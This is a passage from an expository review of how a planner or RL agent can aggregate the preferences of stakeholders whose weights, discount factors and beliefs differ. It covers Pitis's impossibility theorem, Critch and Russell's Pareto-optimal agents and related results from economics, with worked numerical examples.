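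Elicitation asks each respondent to decide how much one group of patients should count against another, so the planner doesn't have to infer this from the patients' own choices. But the planner then has to combine the respondents' weights, which again requires a comparison between people. Suppose one respondent cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and survival on the waiting list. If each person's weights must add up to 1, the average puts 75% of the weight on years of life. If each person's weight vector must instead have Euclidean length 1, the figure is 71%. Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging requires a common normalisation.

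The choice of respondents probably matters more than the normalisation. The 26 respondents came from academic communities, and a survey of patients waiting for a heart might produce quite different weights.

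## Stakeholders who discount the future at different rates

A planner who has agreed on units and weights might expect no further trouble from the weighted sum, because a fixed reward function can express it. This is true only if all stakeholders discount the future at the same rate. Suppose there are two stakeholders with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂, and γ₁ is the larger. The sum of their expected returns is the expected value of

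Σₜ γ₁ᵗ · [R₁(sₜ, aₜ) + (γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ · R₂(sₜ, aₜ)].

If the discount factors are equal, the bracketed term is an ordinary Markovian reward. Otherwise it also depends on the date t, and stakeholder 2's rewards count for steadily less relative to stakeholder 1's as t increases.

Suppose village 1's discount factor is 0.9 a day and village 2's is 0.5, and both value a visit on the first day at 1. On the fifth day, a visit adds 0.66 to the sum if the nurse goes to village 1 and 0.06 if she goes to village 2. A planner who maximizes the plain sum can therefore send her to either village on the first day but must send her to village 1 on the other nine. If the planner first rescales each village's returns to run from 0 to 1, village 2 gets the first three days and village 1 gets the other seven.

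But a planner who starts again with those rescaled weights every morning always finds it best to visit village 2 that day and switch to village 1 three days later. As a result, the planner never switches, and village 1 gets no visits.

### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this kind of postponement with an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and chooses one of them each day. A day of play earns 0.5 for the play objective, which has a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 for the work objective, which has a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds up the two discounted totals:

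| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play for exactly one day. But if the agent recalculates on the second day with the same weights, it gets the same table and plays again. It does this every day and ends up following the first plan, which has the lowest value of the four.

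No fixed reward can prevent this, because the problem has only one state, so the reward for playing has to be the same every day. If playing earns more than working, the agent should always play. If working earns more, it should always work, which gives 3.00 instead of 3.20. If they earn the same, every plan is optimal.

### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the difficulty doesn't depend on this example. The theorem concerns preferences between prospects, where a prospect is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. It has four axioms:

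1. **Expected utility.** Each stakeholder's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the group's.
2. **Dynamic consistency.** Suppose action a comes first whatever happens. The group prefers to continue with policy Π rather than Ω, judged before a, exactly when it prefers Π to Ω after a. The same holds for each stakeholder.
3. **Pareto indifference.** If every stakeholder is indifferent between two prospects, so is the group.
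4. **Technical conditions.** The method of aggregation must work for any stakeholder preferences that satisfy the first two axioms, including preferences with different discount factors. Every stakeholder must also be able to affect the group's ranking, so no weight can be zero.

No group preference satisfies all four if there are at least three policies, none of which is a mixture of the other two.

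The proof expresses the group's value for a prospect in two ways. The first two axioms imply that a prospect's value, for each stakeholder and for the group, is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. We write γ_G for the group's discount factor. The first and third axioms allow us to apply Harsanyi's theorem, so the group's value is also a weighted sum of the stakeholders' values, with the same weights in every state.

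Take two policies that the planner could follow from tomorrow, after the same action today. Let D₁ and D₂ be the amounts by which the first policy is better for each stakeholder, measured from tomorrow. Today's rewards are the same either way and cancel out. One way to find the group's difference as of today is to discount each stakeholder's difference and then add. The other is to add first and then apply the group's discount factor. The results must agree:

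w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂ = γ_G · (w₁D₁ + w₂D₂).

If stakeholder 2 is indifferent between two policies and stakeholder 1 is not, then D₂ = 0 and the equation reduces to γ₁ = γ_G. If only stakeholder 1 is indifferent, it reduces to γ₂ = γ_G. The two stakeholders' discount factors must therefore be equal, which contradicts the fourth axiom. Pitis finds such pairs of policies by mixing two policies in the proportions that make a stakeholder indifferent between the mixture and a third policy.

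In the example, the group would have to use a discount factor of 0.5 when only play is at stake and 0.9 when only work is at stake. This also violates Bowling and colleagues' temporal γ-indifference axiom, which requires any event that shrinks later differences in value to shrink them all by the same factor.

A planner could avoid the problem by imposing one discount factor on everyone, and Pitis asks whether some "objective" time preference might justify this. But the planner would then sometimes override a preference that every stakeholder shares. Pitis instead keeps all four axioms and drops a separate assumption, that the group's preferences about the future don't depend on the past.

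### Adjusting the weights

The repair is to multiply each stakeholder's weight by that stakeholder's own discount factor after every step:

wᵢ(next step) = γᵢ · wᵢ(this step).

In the example, the weights of play and work both start at 1. On the second day they are 0.5 and 0.9, so playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent therefore works, and it keeps working because the weight of play falls faster than the weight of work.

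Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, had already derived this rule for groups of people and shown that it is equivalent to holding the weights constant and measuring everyone's utility from the original starting date. The rule therefore commits the planner to the calculation made on that date.

If the discount factors are constant, the planner only has to add the date to the state, which takes far less memory than the running totals that nonlinear welfare requires. Pitis also allows discount factors that vary with the state and action, in which case the planner must store one number per stakeholder. Feinberg and Shwartz also add the date to the state in *Mixed Criteria*, which turns a problem with several discount factors into a standard one.

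The rule fixes only the ratios between the weights, so any group discount factor γ_G is allowed as long as γ_G · wᵢ(next step) = γᵢ · wᵢ(this step). Pitis suggests setting γ_G to the highest individual factor or choosing it so that the weights always add up to 1, but leaves the choice as an open normative question. From a given starting point, the choice doesn't affect which policy is best, because a reward t steps away counts for γ_Gᵗ times the stakeholder's weight at that step, which by the rule equals their original weight times γᵢᵗ. The choice matters only when comparing situations with different pasts.

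### When to renovate a hotel

In the work-and-play example, the objectives differ in both what they reward and how they discount. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* shows that different discount factors alone can cause the problem. Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them $3 million a year. They can renovate in any year, which costs each of them $1 million that year and raises each owner's earnings to $6 million in every later year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

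Alice would renovate at once and Bob never would. If they wait k years first, the sum of their returns is

13.5 + 2 · (2/3)ᵏ − 2.5 · (1/3)ᵏ.

| Years of waiting | Alice's return ($ million) | Bob's return ($ million) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| 1 | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14 |
| 2 | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| 3 | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14 |
| Never renovate | 9 | 4.5 | 13.5 |

The sum is highest if they wait two years. A planner who restarts the calculation each year always finds a two-year wait best, so the renovation never happens and the sum is 13.5.

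A memoryless policy can do slightly better by randomising. If the planner renovates with probability 1/4 each year, the expected sum is 13.67. The best probability is about 0.19, but it raises the expected sum by less than 0.01. The paper assigns the probability of 1/4 to waiting instead, which would give only about 13.25.

If Alice and Bob shared a discount factor, memory wouldn't help, because some memoryless policy would have the same occupancy measure as the two-year wait. Since their factors differ, the wait has two occupancy measures, one for each, and a memoryless policy that matches Alice's doesn't match Bob's.

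### Counting steps is easier than doing without memory

Memoryless policies are simpler, but *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* proves that deciding whether any memoryless policy achieves a given total welfare is NP-hard, even with only two stakeholders who receive identical rewards.

The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned "true" or "false" so that every clause, such as "x or not-y or z", contains at least one true statement. In the MDP, each statement is a state with two actions. One action gives a reward of −1 now and 1 at every later step, and the other does the reverse. The discount factors are 0.54 and 0.4, chosen so that the second action is better for the sum if the process reaches the state after two steps and the first is better if it reaches it after three.

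Short routes start from variables, and each must pass through either a statement or its negation. Long routes start from clauses, and each must pass through one of its clause's statements. A memoryless policy must take the same action in a state regardless of when it arrives there. It can therefore do as well as possible on every route only if no statement is on both a short route and a long one, which is possible exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A policy that counts steps avoids this restriction because it can act differently on early and late arrivals.

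The algorithm for finding the best policy of this kind has three stages:

1. Solve the problem for the most patient stakeholder alone. If several actions are equally good, let the next most patient stakeholder choose among them, and so on. The result is the long-run policy.
2. Calculate how much each stakeholder would gain or lose from a single departure from the long-run policy. After j steps, stakeholder i's gain or loss shrinks to γᵢʲ times its original size. The most patient stakeholder's loss shrinks most slowly, so after some number of steps no departure is worth making.
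3. Work backwards through the steps before that point to find the best departures.

For the hotel, the long-run policy is to renovate at once, which is Alice's favourite and gives a sum of 13. If the planner waits a year first, Bob gains 1.67 and Alice loses 0.67, a net gain of 1. In a second year of waiting, Bob gains 0.56 and Alice loses 0.44, a net gain of 0.11. In a third year, Bob would gain 0.19 but Alice would lose 0.30, so the planner renovates after two years, which gives a sum of 14.11.

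The running time is polynomial if the discount factors are not too close together. One family of examples requires 762 steps of working backwards with factors of 0.5263 and 0.5238, but 120,324 steps with factors of 0.50251 and 0.50249. The number of steps matters only to a planner who needs the exact optimum. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, proves that a planner can get arbitrarily close to the optimum by planning for a limited number of steps and then following any fixed policy. With factors near 0.5, rewards after the thirtieth step are discounted to about a billionth of their original size.

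In tests on randomly generated MDPs with two actions per state, computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of states, up to 2,000, and polynomially with the number of stakeholders, up to 101. When the ratio between two stakeholders' discount factors rose from 1.32 to 16, the time fell from about 0.3 seconds to 0.01. Another test used up to 100,000 states with six stakeholders, but the reported times exclude the first stage, which took most of the time in large problems. The method is therefore about as practical as solving an ordinary MDP once for each stakeholder.

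Part of this result is older than the paper suggests. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* had already shown that memoryless policies can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount when the objective is a sum of rewards with different discount factors. It also proved that, with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy stops depending on the date after a certain time, and gave an algorithm for finding such a policy. The newer paper's main additions seem to be the hardness proof and the experiments.

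### Theorems about groups from economics

Economists had studied the same conflict without MDPs. Zuber (2011), in *The aggregation of preferences*, considers a planner who respects unanimity, ignores the past and sticks to earlier plans. The planner's welfare function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. If the planner's preferences are also stationary, meaning that the ranking of two futures stays the same when both are delayed equally, then everyone must have the same constant discount rate.

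In Zuber's setting, each person can have a separate stream of consumption. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, study a group that shares one stream, such as a household budget. In their example, two people have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8, and the group adds up their utilities. Receiving 10 units today is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and 15 tomorrow is worth 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5, so the group takes the 10 today. If both options are delayed by a day, the totals are 13 and 13.35, and the group prefers to wait for the 15. The group is biased towards the present even though each person's preferences are consistent over time. With discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight on a reward t steps away is 1/(1 + t). This is hyperbolic discounting, which psychologists often use to describe impulsive individuals.

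The obvious remedy is to give the group an average discount factor, but this can override a unanimous preference. Suppose one person has a factor of 0, another has a factor of 1 and the group uses 0.5. A proposal would change consumption on three successive days by +1, −6 and +6. With discount factor δ, the proposal is worth

1 − 6δ + 6δ².

This equals 1 for both people but −0.5 for the group, so the group rejects a change that both people want. Jackson and Yariv prove that a group can respect unanimity and discount at a constant rate only by adopting the discount factor of one of its members. If all the members have different discount factors, the group must adopt that member's preferences entirely.

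Voting doesn't produce a sensible compromise either, as adding a third person with a factor of 0.5 and a second proposal with changes of +2, −6 and +3 shows. The people with factors of 0 and 1 prefer the first proposal to no change, those with 0 and 0.5 prefer the second proposal to the first, and those with 0.5 and 1 prefer no change to the second proposal. These majorities form a cycle, so the group's preferences don't match those of the person with the middle discount factor.

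Jackson and Yariv conclude that groups must be time-inconsistent unless one member dictates. Millner and Heal reply that this conclusion combines two different requirements, time consistency (also called dynamic consistency) and time invariance, which means ranking futures the same way whatever the date. Any two of time consistency, time invariance and stationarity imply the third. A group whose members have different discount factors can't be stationary, so it can't be both consistent and invariant, but it can choose which to give up. It is invariant if it keeps its members' weights fixed, and consistent if it multiplies each member's weight by that member's discount factor each period.

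The same distinction affects how to read the experimental evidence. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose payment schedules for other people with different discount factors. Three-quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% met the researchers' definition of consistency. Millner and Heal object that each subject made one-off choices between complete schedules, whereas testing time consistency would require paying out the first instalment and then having the subject choose again. They also cite a study of household spending in which Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model with fixed weights and a single discount factor but found considerable support for one with changing weights. If the second model is right, households may already do something like Pitis's repair.

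### How the most patient stakeholder comes to decide

Under the repair, the ratio of stakeholder 2's weight to stakeholder 1's after t steps is (γ₂/γ₁)ᵗ times its original value. For villages with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the ratio falls to less than 0.3% of its original value after ten days. Even with factors of 0.99 and 0.98, it falls below 1% after about 500 steps. In the long run, the policy therefore follows the most patient stakeholder's preferences and uses the others' only to break ties.

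Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, reviews models in which people with different discount factors share an economy's output. With two people, the less patient person's consumption eventually falls towards zero in every Pareto-optimal allocation that gives both some weight, however small the difference in patience. Pakhnin regards this as a reason to question Pareto optimality as a standard in such models. But the less patient person consumes more at the start in exchange, and would have accepted the trade on the first day.

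The main ethical question is whether that acceptance should still bind people later. Millner and Heal show that observed choices can't answer it, because someone with a constant discount factor makes the same choices whether they care about their whole life since the starting date or only about what is still to come. If village 2 cares about the whole posting as seen from the first day, a visit on the eighth day still matters little to it when that day comes, but if it cares only about the future, it wants a visit that day as much as it ever did.

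In an example from Millner and Heal, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit equal shares of a fortune at age 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who reapplied the original equal weights would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would find this unfair to Bertha, so here it seems right to keep to the original division.

Their other case is a country that discovers an oil field large enough to last for generations. The people alive at each date decide how much to extract, and they disagree about how much future generations should count. Millner and Heal expect each generation to weigh its own members' opinions afresh. They are predicting this, not defending it, but it would be hard to justify making people follow a plan because it suited the time preferences of citizens who died before they were born.

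Pitis makes this objection to dynamic consistency itself, which in effect lets the preferences of the first period override those of all later periods. Giving every future generation a positive weight doesn't solve the problem. If there are infinitely many generations, their weights must have a finite sum, so the generations after some date have almost no weight combined, and a finite number of early generations still decides the outcome.

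Ignoring time altogether doesn't work either. In the work-and-play example, the best policy that treats every day alike is to work every day, which yields 3.00. Playing on the first day raises this to 3.20 for the first decision-maker without making later ones worse off, but a planner that ignores time would miss this improvement.

### Letting old weights fade

Pitis proposes two compromises, both of which rely on the first decision-maker caring little about the distant future. Playing once and then working for 30 days is already worth about 3.09 to them, whatever happens afterwards. One compromise is therefore to follow the first decision-maker's plan for N steps, reset the weights and start again. However, the agent then plays every N days, because each reset makes playing first attractive again.

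The second compromise, historical discounting, makes old weights fade gradually. At each step, the planner updates stakeholder i's weight to

η · (γᵢ/γ_G) · (current weight) + (1 − η) · (fresh weight),

where η is a number between 0 and 1. At η = 1 this is the original repair, and at η = 0 the planner starts afresh at every step. For values in between, the first decision-maker's influence shrinks over time but never disappears completely.

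Here the choice of γ_G affects behaviour, which it did not do before, because it determines how large the old weights are relative to the fresh ones. In the work-and-play example with η = 0.65, the agent plays for three days and then works for ever if γ_G is 0.9, but plays for ever if γ_G is 1. A planner who uses historical discounting therefore has to decide how to set γ_G, which Pitis leaves open.

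To test the idea, Pitis lets the agent's preferences change. Over the first ten steps, the original play objective gives way to one that values only occasional play. The new objective has a discount factor of 0.9 and pays 0.5 for a day of play only if the agent hasn't played on any of the previous nine days. The table gives the best behaviour for each η and its value to the first decision-maker, who still has the original preferences:

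| η | Best behaviour | Value to the first decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.30 | Play for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.50 | Play for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.90 | Play once, work for 14 days, then play every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.95 | Play once, work for 23 days, then play every 10 days | 3.163 |
| 0.98 | Play once, work for 50 days, then play every 10 days | 3.198 |
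| 1 | Play once, then work for ever | 3.200 |

At η = 0.90, the first decision-maker keeps 97% of the best possible value, and the agent adopts the new preferences after about two weeks. The compromise loses little value partly because nothing in this example is irreversible, so a day of play leaves the agent with the same options as before. If the first generation could empty the oil field, fading its weights afterwards would not restore the oil.

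Fading weights also make less sense when the stakeholders stay the same. With the twins, Ada's weight would partly recover as the original division faded, and the planner would eventually transfer some of Bertha's savings to her. For a fixed group with a clear starting date, such as the two villages during a single posting, the planner has good reason to keep η at 1. A lower value is easier to defend when later decisions affect people who had no say in the first one.

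## Stakeholders who hold different beliefs

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities, and an MDP has one set of transition probabilities for all its stakeholders. If the stakeholders disagree about how the world works, they may all prefer a policy that no fixed weighted sum would select.

### Betting on the colour of a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

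An equal split is worth 20 to each. The robot could instead give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Alice then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and Bob, given his own beliefs, expects the same.

A robot with fixed weights won't do this. Suppose it looks at the cake and then maximises r times Alice's utility plus (1 − r) times Bob's. Whatever the cake's colour, giving Alice everything scores 30r, splitting scores 20, and giving Bob everything scores 30(1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it all to Alice if r is higher, and gives it all to Bob if r is lower. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options tie and the robot could choose between them based on the colour, but one person would still never get more than half the cake, so their expected utility would be at most 20.

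The bet is attractive only because the disagreement is large. If each were 60% sure of their colour, they would expect 18 from the bet and prefer to split. The bet is better than splitting when both are more than two-thirds sure.

### How the weights change

As with shared beliefs, every Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum of expected utilities, but each expectation now uses that stakeholder's own beliefs. With weights w_A and w_B, the sum can be broken up by what the robot might observe:

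Σ over o of [ w_A · P_A(o) · E_A(U_A | o) + w_B · P_B(o) · E_B(U_B | o) ],

where P_A(o) is the probability that Alice gives to observation o. The robot can choose a different action for each observation, so it should maximise each bracket separately. Inside the bracket, Alice's weight is no longer w_A but w_A · P_A(o). With equal starting weights, the cake example works out as follows:

| Colour seen | Alice's new weight | Bob's new weight | Score: all to Alice | Score: half each | Score: all to Bob |
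|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 13.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 1.5 | 10 | 13.5 |

Critch and Russell prove the same result for any number of steps. A Pareto-optimal agent multiplies each stakeholder's starting weight by the probability that stakeholder assigned to the agent's observations so far, given the agent's actions. It judges an action's value to each stakeholder using that stakeholder's own beliefs, updated on the observations. If all stakeholders share the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, so their relative weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

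The update has the same form as Bayes' rule. The agent behaves as if a hidden coin toss at the start had picked either Alice or Bob as the person whose beliefs about the world are true and whose utility is the right one to pursue. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this coin a fiction, because nothing about how the world works makes either person's interests more important.

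Small disagreements can become decisive if the agent runs for long enough. Suppose village 1 thinks it rains on 70% of days, village 2 thinks it rains on 50%, and the weather makes no difference to the nurse's work. Each rainy day multiplies the ratio of village 1's weight to village 2's by 1.4, and each dry day multiplies it by 0.6. If it rains on 70 of the first 100 days, village 1's slightly better forecast gives it about 3,700 times the weight of village 2, and the nurse then never goes to village 2.

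### Negotiable reinforcement learning

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built an agent that follows this rule. They describe each stakeholder's beliefs and utility as a partially observable MDP, in which the agent's observations may not reveal the full state. They then combine these models into one, with a hidden variable indicating whose model is correct, and solve it with a standard algorithm. Each stakeholder's current weight is the probability the agent assigns to that stakeholder's model being correct.

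In the experiment, the agent moved across a grid that represents a frozen lake. Stakeholder 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would work as intended. Stakeholder 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping in another direction.

In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. Stakeholder 1 had given those eight successes a probability of 100%, and stakeholder 2 had given them 0.8⁸, or about 17%, so the ratio of their weights had shifted in stakeholder 1's favour by a factor of about six. In a slippery world, the agent's first move failed. Stakeholder 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. If stakeholder 1 had allowed a 1% chance of slipping, its weight relative to stakeholder 2's would have fallen to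 a twentieth of its earlier value, and later successes could have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing stakeholder would expect at each point, given its own beliefs. Stakeholder 2 stayed optimistic until the agent turned away from goal 2, when its expectations fell sharply. Stakeholder 1's expectations collapsed after the first slip. The agent behaved as the theorem predicts, and the runs show when a stakeholder might be tempted to stop cooperating.

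### Spurious unanimity

Alice and Bob both prefer the bet, but they can't both be right. If the true probability of red is q, the bet is worth 30q to Alice and 30(1 − q) to Bob. These add up to 30, while an equal split gives a total of 40. Both expect to gain from the bet only because they assign different probabilities to red.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argues that a planner has no reason to respect agreement of this kind. In one example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some expect it to end a traditional way of life that they dislike. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to add a little convenience without disturbing it. Mongin calls their agreement spurious because their reasons conflict, and the planner can take reasons only from the people themselves. The unanimous vote therefore doesn't settle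 whether to build the bridge, though building it could still be right.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and losing at −5, so each accepts only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths. They propose requiring society to follow a unanimous preference only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. From this weaker condition they prove that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its belief is a weighted sum of individual beliefs, with weights that add up to 1. The two sets of weights can be chosen separately.

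With equal weights in both sums, the robot splits the cake whatever its colour. It can still learn from Alice's success. If it starts by giving each person's model a probability of 50%, it raises Alice's to 90% after seeing red and relies more on her model in later predictions. But it still counts her interests and Bob's equally. This seems to me the better rule for a planner like the nurse's, because forecasting well is a reason to trust a village's forecasts, not to give it more care.

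This approach requires giving up some unanimous preferences. Mongin describes an impossibility theorem showing that a planner who maximises expected utility with a single belief can't respect every unanimous preference unless one person dictates either its beliefs or its utilities. Critch and Russell's agent avoids the theorem by treating whose utility to pursue as one more uncertain fact about the world.

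*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a less restrictive test. Everyone must prefer the deal, and there must also be some single belief under which they would all still prefer it. The cake bet fails because Alice gains only if the probability of red is above two-thirds and Bob only if it is below one-third. The test still allows a start-up founder who is 90% sure of success to sell half the profits to an investor who puts the chance at 30%. The investor pays the initial $1 million and gets half of a possible $10 million, so both prefer the deal at either probability. The planner can apply the test without knowing anyone's beliefs, provided it knows their utilities.

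Averaging beliefs can mislead when people have private information. Mongin gives an example with an urn in which, say, 10% of the balls are white. Two people each draw a ball in secret and put it back, and an observer asks them for the probability that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew white will answer 10%, the chance that the other person also drew white. If both answer 10%, the average is 10%, but the observer can work out that both drew white and that the total is certainly even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that restricting the Pareto principle to agreed probabilities doesn't remove this difficulty. The difficulty disappears if the two people first tell each other what they drew.

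### When the agent knows better

Pitis objects that the bet-settling policy is socially suboptimal when the agent has better information than the stakeholders. Suppose the robot has good evidence that the cake is 95% likely to be red. It would then estimate that the bet is worth 28.5 to Alice and 1.5 to Bob, so it would carry out an agreement that it expects to leave Bob with almost nothing.

The agent must judge each action by the stakeholder's own beliefs, which creates a similar problem even without a bet. If village 2 wrongly believes that a tonic cures malaria, a nurse who knows better must still count the tonic as a large benefit to village 2, unless the nurse's observations are enough to change the village's mind.

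Pitis suggests trying to unify the probabilities, for example by evaluating everyone's utilities with the agent's own model. This removes the bet and lets Harsanyi's theorem apply again, but it also overrides the stakeholders' beliefs, and the agent's model could be the wrong one. This approach is easier to justify if the agent can first show the stakeholders its evidence.

### Why anyone would accept the bet

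In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch says he doesn't regard the theorem as a recommendation, and that following it could lead to many bad outcomes. He argues for Pareto optimality on the grounds that it makes cooperation more likely. If Alice and Bob could each expect 25 by going their separate ways, neither would join an arrangement that splits the cake, but both would accept the bet. Critch and Russell have in mind countries that might otherwise race to build rival AI systems, which would leave less time to make them safe.

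This defence applies to parties who can walk away. The nurse's planner already has authority over both villages' visits and doesn't need to attract them with a bet that one of them will lose. Even when parties join voluntarily, Critch worries that people could sign up because the policy looks good to all of them, and that those with mistaken beliefs would then lose more influence at every step. Parties with more resources also usually predict better, so the rule could increase existing advantages.

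After the robot sees a red cake, Bob will want to renegotiate. He has a stronger complaint than Benjamin, who asked his mother to toss the coin again after accepting odds that everyone agreed on, because Bob accepted the bet through being wrong about the odds. But if Bob can insist on half the cake whenever he loses, Alice can expect only 0.9 × 20 = 18 from the bet, so she would rather split the cake from the start and get 20. Critch and Russell accept that the benefits depend on the parties being willing to honour the agreement after its bets are settled.

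Critch would prefer that the parties share information before they agree on a policy, because evidence can change beliefs, though preferences may have to stay as they are. Filan raises Robert Aumann's theorem that people with the same prior beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree. Critch replies that people rarely have the same priors, and that apparent disagreements often turn out to be misunderstandings. This is plausible, but frequent misunderstandings would count against using the bet-settling rule, because Critch and Russell's model assumes that the stakeholders know exactly what the others believe.

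Stakeholders may also misreport their beliefs, a problem that Critch's earlier paper leaves open. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Bob is honest, but Alice claims to think that red and green are equally likely. After red, Alice's and Bob's weights are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.1, and she gets the whole cake. After green, the ratio is 0.5 to 0.9, and she still gets half, because splitting the cake scores 28 and giving it all to Bob scores 27. By her true beliefs, Alice expects 29 instead of the 27 she would expect if she reported honestly. Bob expects 18, less than he would get from an equal split.

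### Two ways for weights to depend on the past

The rule for different beliefs resembles the one for different discount factors. After every step, the planner multiplies each stakeholder's weight by the probability that the stakeholder gave to the latest observation, given the earlier ones. If the stakeholders' discount factors also differ, the planner multiplies each weight by the stakeholder's discount factor as well.

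Under both rules the weights depend on the past, but when stakeholders hold different beliefs, knowing the date is not enough to set the weights. The planner must keep a running number for each stakeholder that depends on what has actually happened, and also track how each stakeholder's beliefs have changed. The robot in the cake example needs no memory only because it makes a single decision and can see the colour when it does.

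A stakeholder who loses influence because of their beliefs may also never receive what they traded it for. By contrast, an impatient village gives up later visits in exchange for earlier ones, which it does receive. Bob gives up the cake if it is red in exchange for the cake if it is green, so he gets nothing if it is red.

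## How the reward's time horizon shapes long-run welfare

Even when all stakeholders share the same beliefs and discount factor, the planner must still decide how to trade gains now against gains later. The discount factor determines this tradeoff, while the welfare function determines how to trade one stakeholder's gains against another's, and a planner can get one right and the other wrong.

Suppose the planner can take 10 units of group welfare now, or invest and get 8 now plus 1 more at every later step. Investing is worth

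8 + γ + γ² + … = 8 + γ/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 10 only if γ is above 2/3. With γ = 0.5 it is worth 9, and with γ = 0.9 it is worth 17. An engineer who lowers γ to make training easier may therefore reverse the decision.

The planner could also divide the same units between two villages. Each village gets 5 if the planner takes everything now, and 4 now if the planner invests. For each welfare function, the table gives the discount factor above which investing is better when the planner applies that function to the villages' returns.

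| Who gets the later units | Sum | Nash product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both villages, half a unit each | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Village 2 only | 0.67 | 0.69 | never |

In the first row, the decision to invest depends only on the horizon. In the second, a planner who maximizes the minimum never invests, however patient, because village 1 gives up a unit and gets nothing back.

A planner can also drop discounting and maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. Investing then scores 1 and taking the 10 units scores 0. But rewards that last only for a limited time don't affect this average, so the planner would choose the same investment over a million units now, and would rank investing today no higher than investing after a thousand steps.

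A discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ approaches the average reward as γ approaches 1. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020) studies generalised Gini welfare under both criteria and bounds the error from using a policy optimal for discounted rewards in place of one optimal for average rewards. A γ close to 1 is often a sensible compromise, since it favours lasting gains without ignoring the early steps.

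### Helping the worst-off or maximising immediate gains

Wu, Abebe and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics*, study a population of N people, of whom a planner can help M at each step. Help raises a person's welfare by f on average, and everyone who goes without help loses g on average. Both amounts depend on how well off the person already is. The paper mainly compares two kinds of policy:

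- The worst-off policy helps the M people with the lowest welfare.
- The greedy policy helps the M people for whom help makes the largest immediate difference. That difference is f + g, because help adds f and also prevents the loss of g.

Wu and colleagues call these policies Rawlsian and utilitarian, but they judge both by a utilitarian measure, the average growth of welfare per person in the long run. Their main theorem says that the worst-off policy does at least as well as the greedy one under three conditions:

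1. Better-off people gain at least as much from help as worse-off people, and lose no more without it.
2. The lowest and highest possible values of f and g, written f⁻, f⁺, g⁻ and g⁺, are the same for everyone.
3. Help can keep everyone afloat even when returns are lowest and losses are highest, so M · f⁻ > (N − M) · g⁺. The paper calls this the survival condition.

For the greedy policy, the proof also requires f + g to increase with welfare. The opposite of survival is the ruin condition, M · f⁺ < (N − M) · g⁻, under which help can't offset the losses even at its most effective. The long-run growth rates per person are:

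| Policy | Under survival | Under ruin |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-off | [M · f⁺ − (N − M) · g⁻] / N | [M · f⁻ − (N − M) · g⁺] / N |
| Greedy | [M · f⁺ − (N − M) · g⁺] / N | [M · f⁺ − (N − M) · g⁺] / N |

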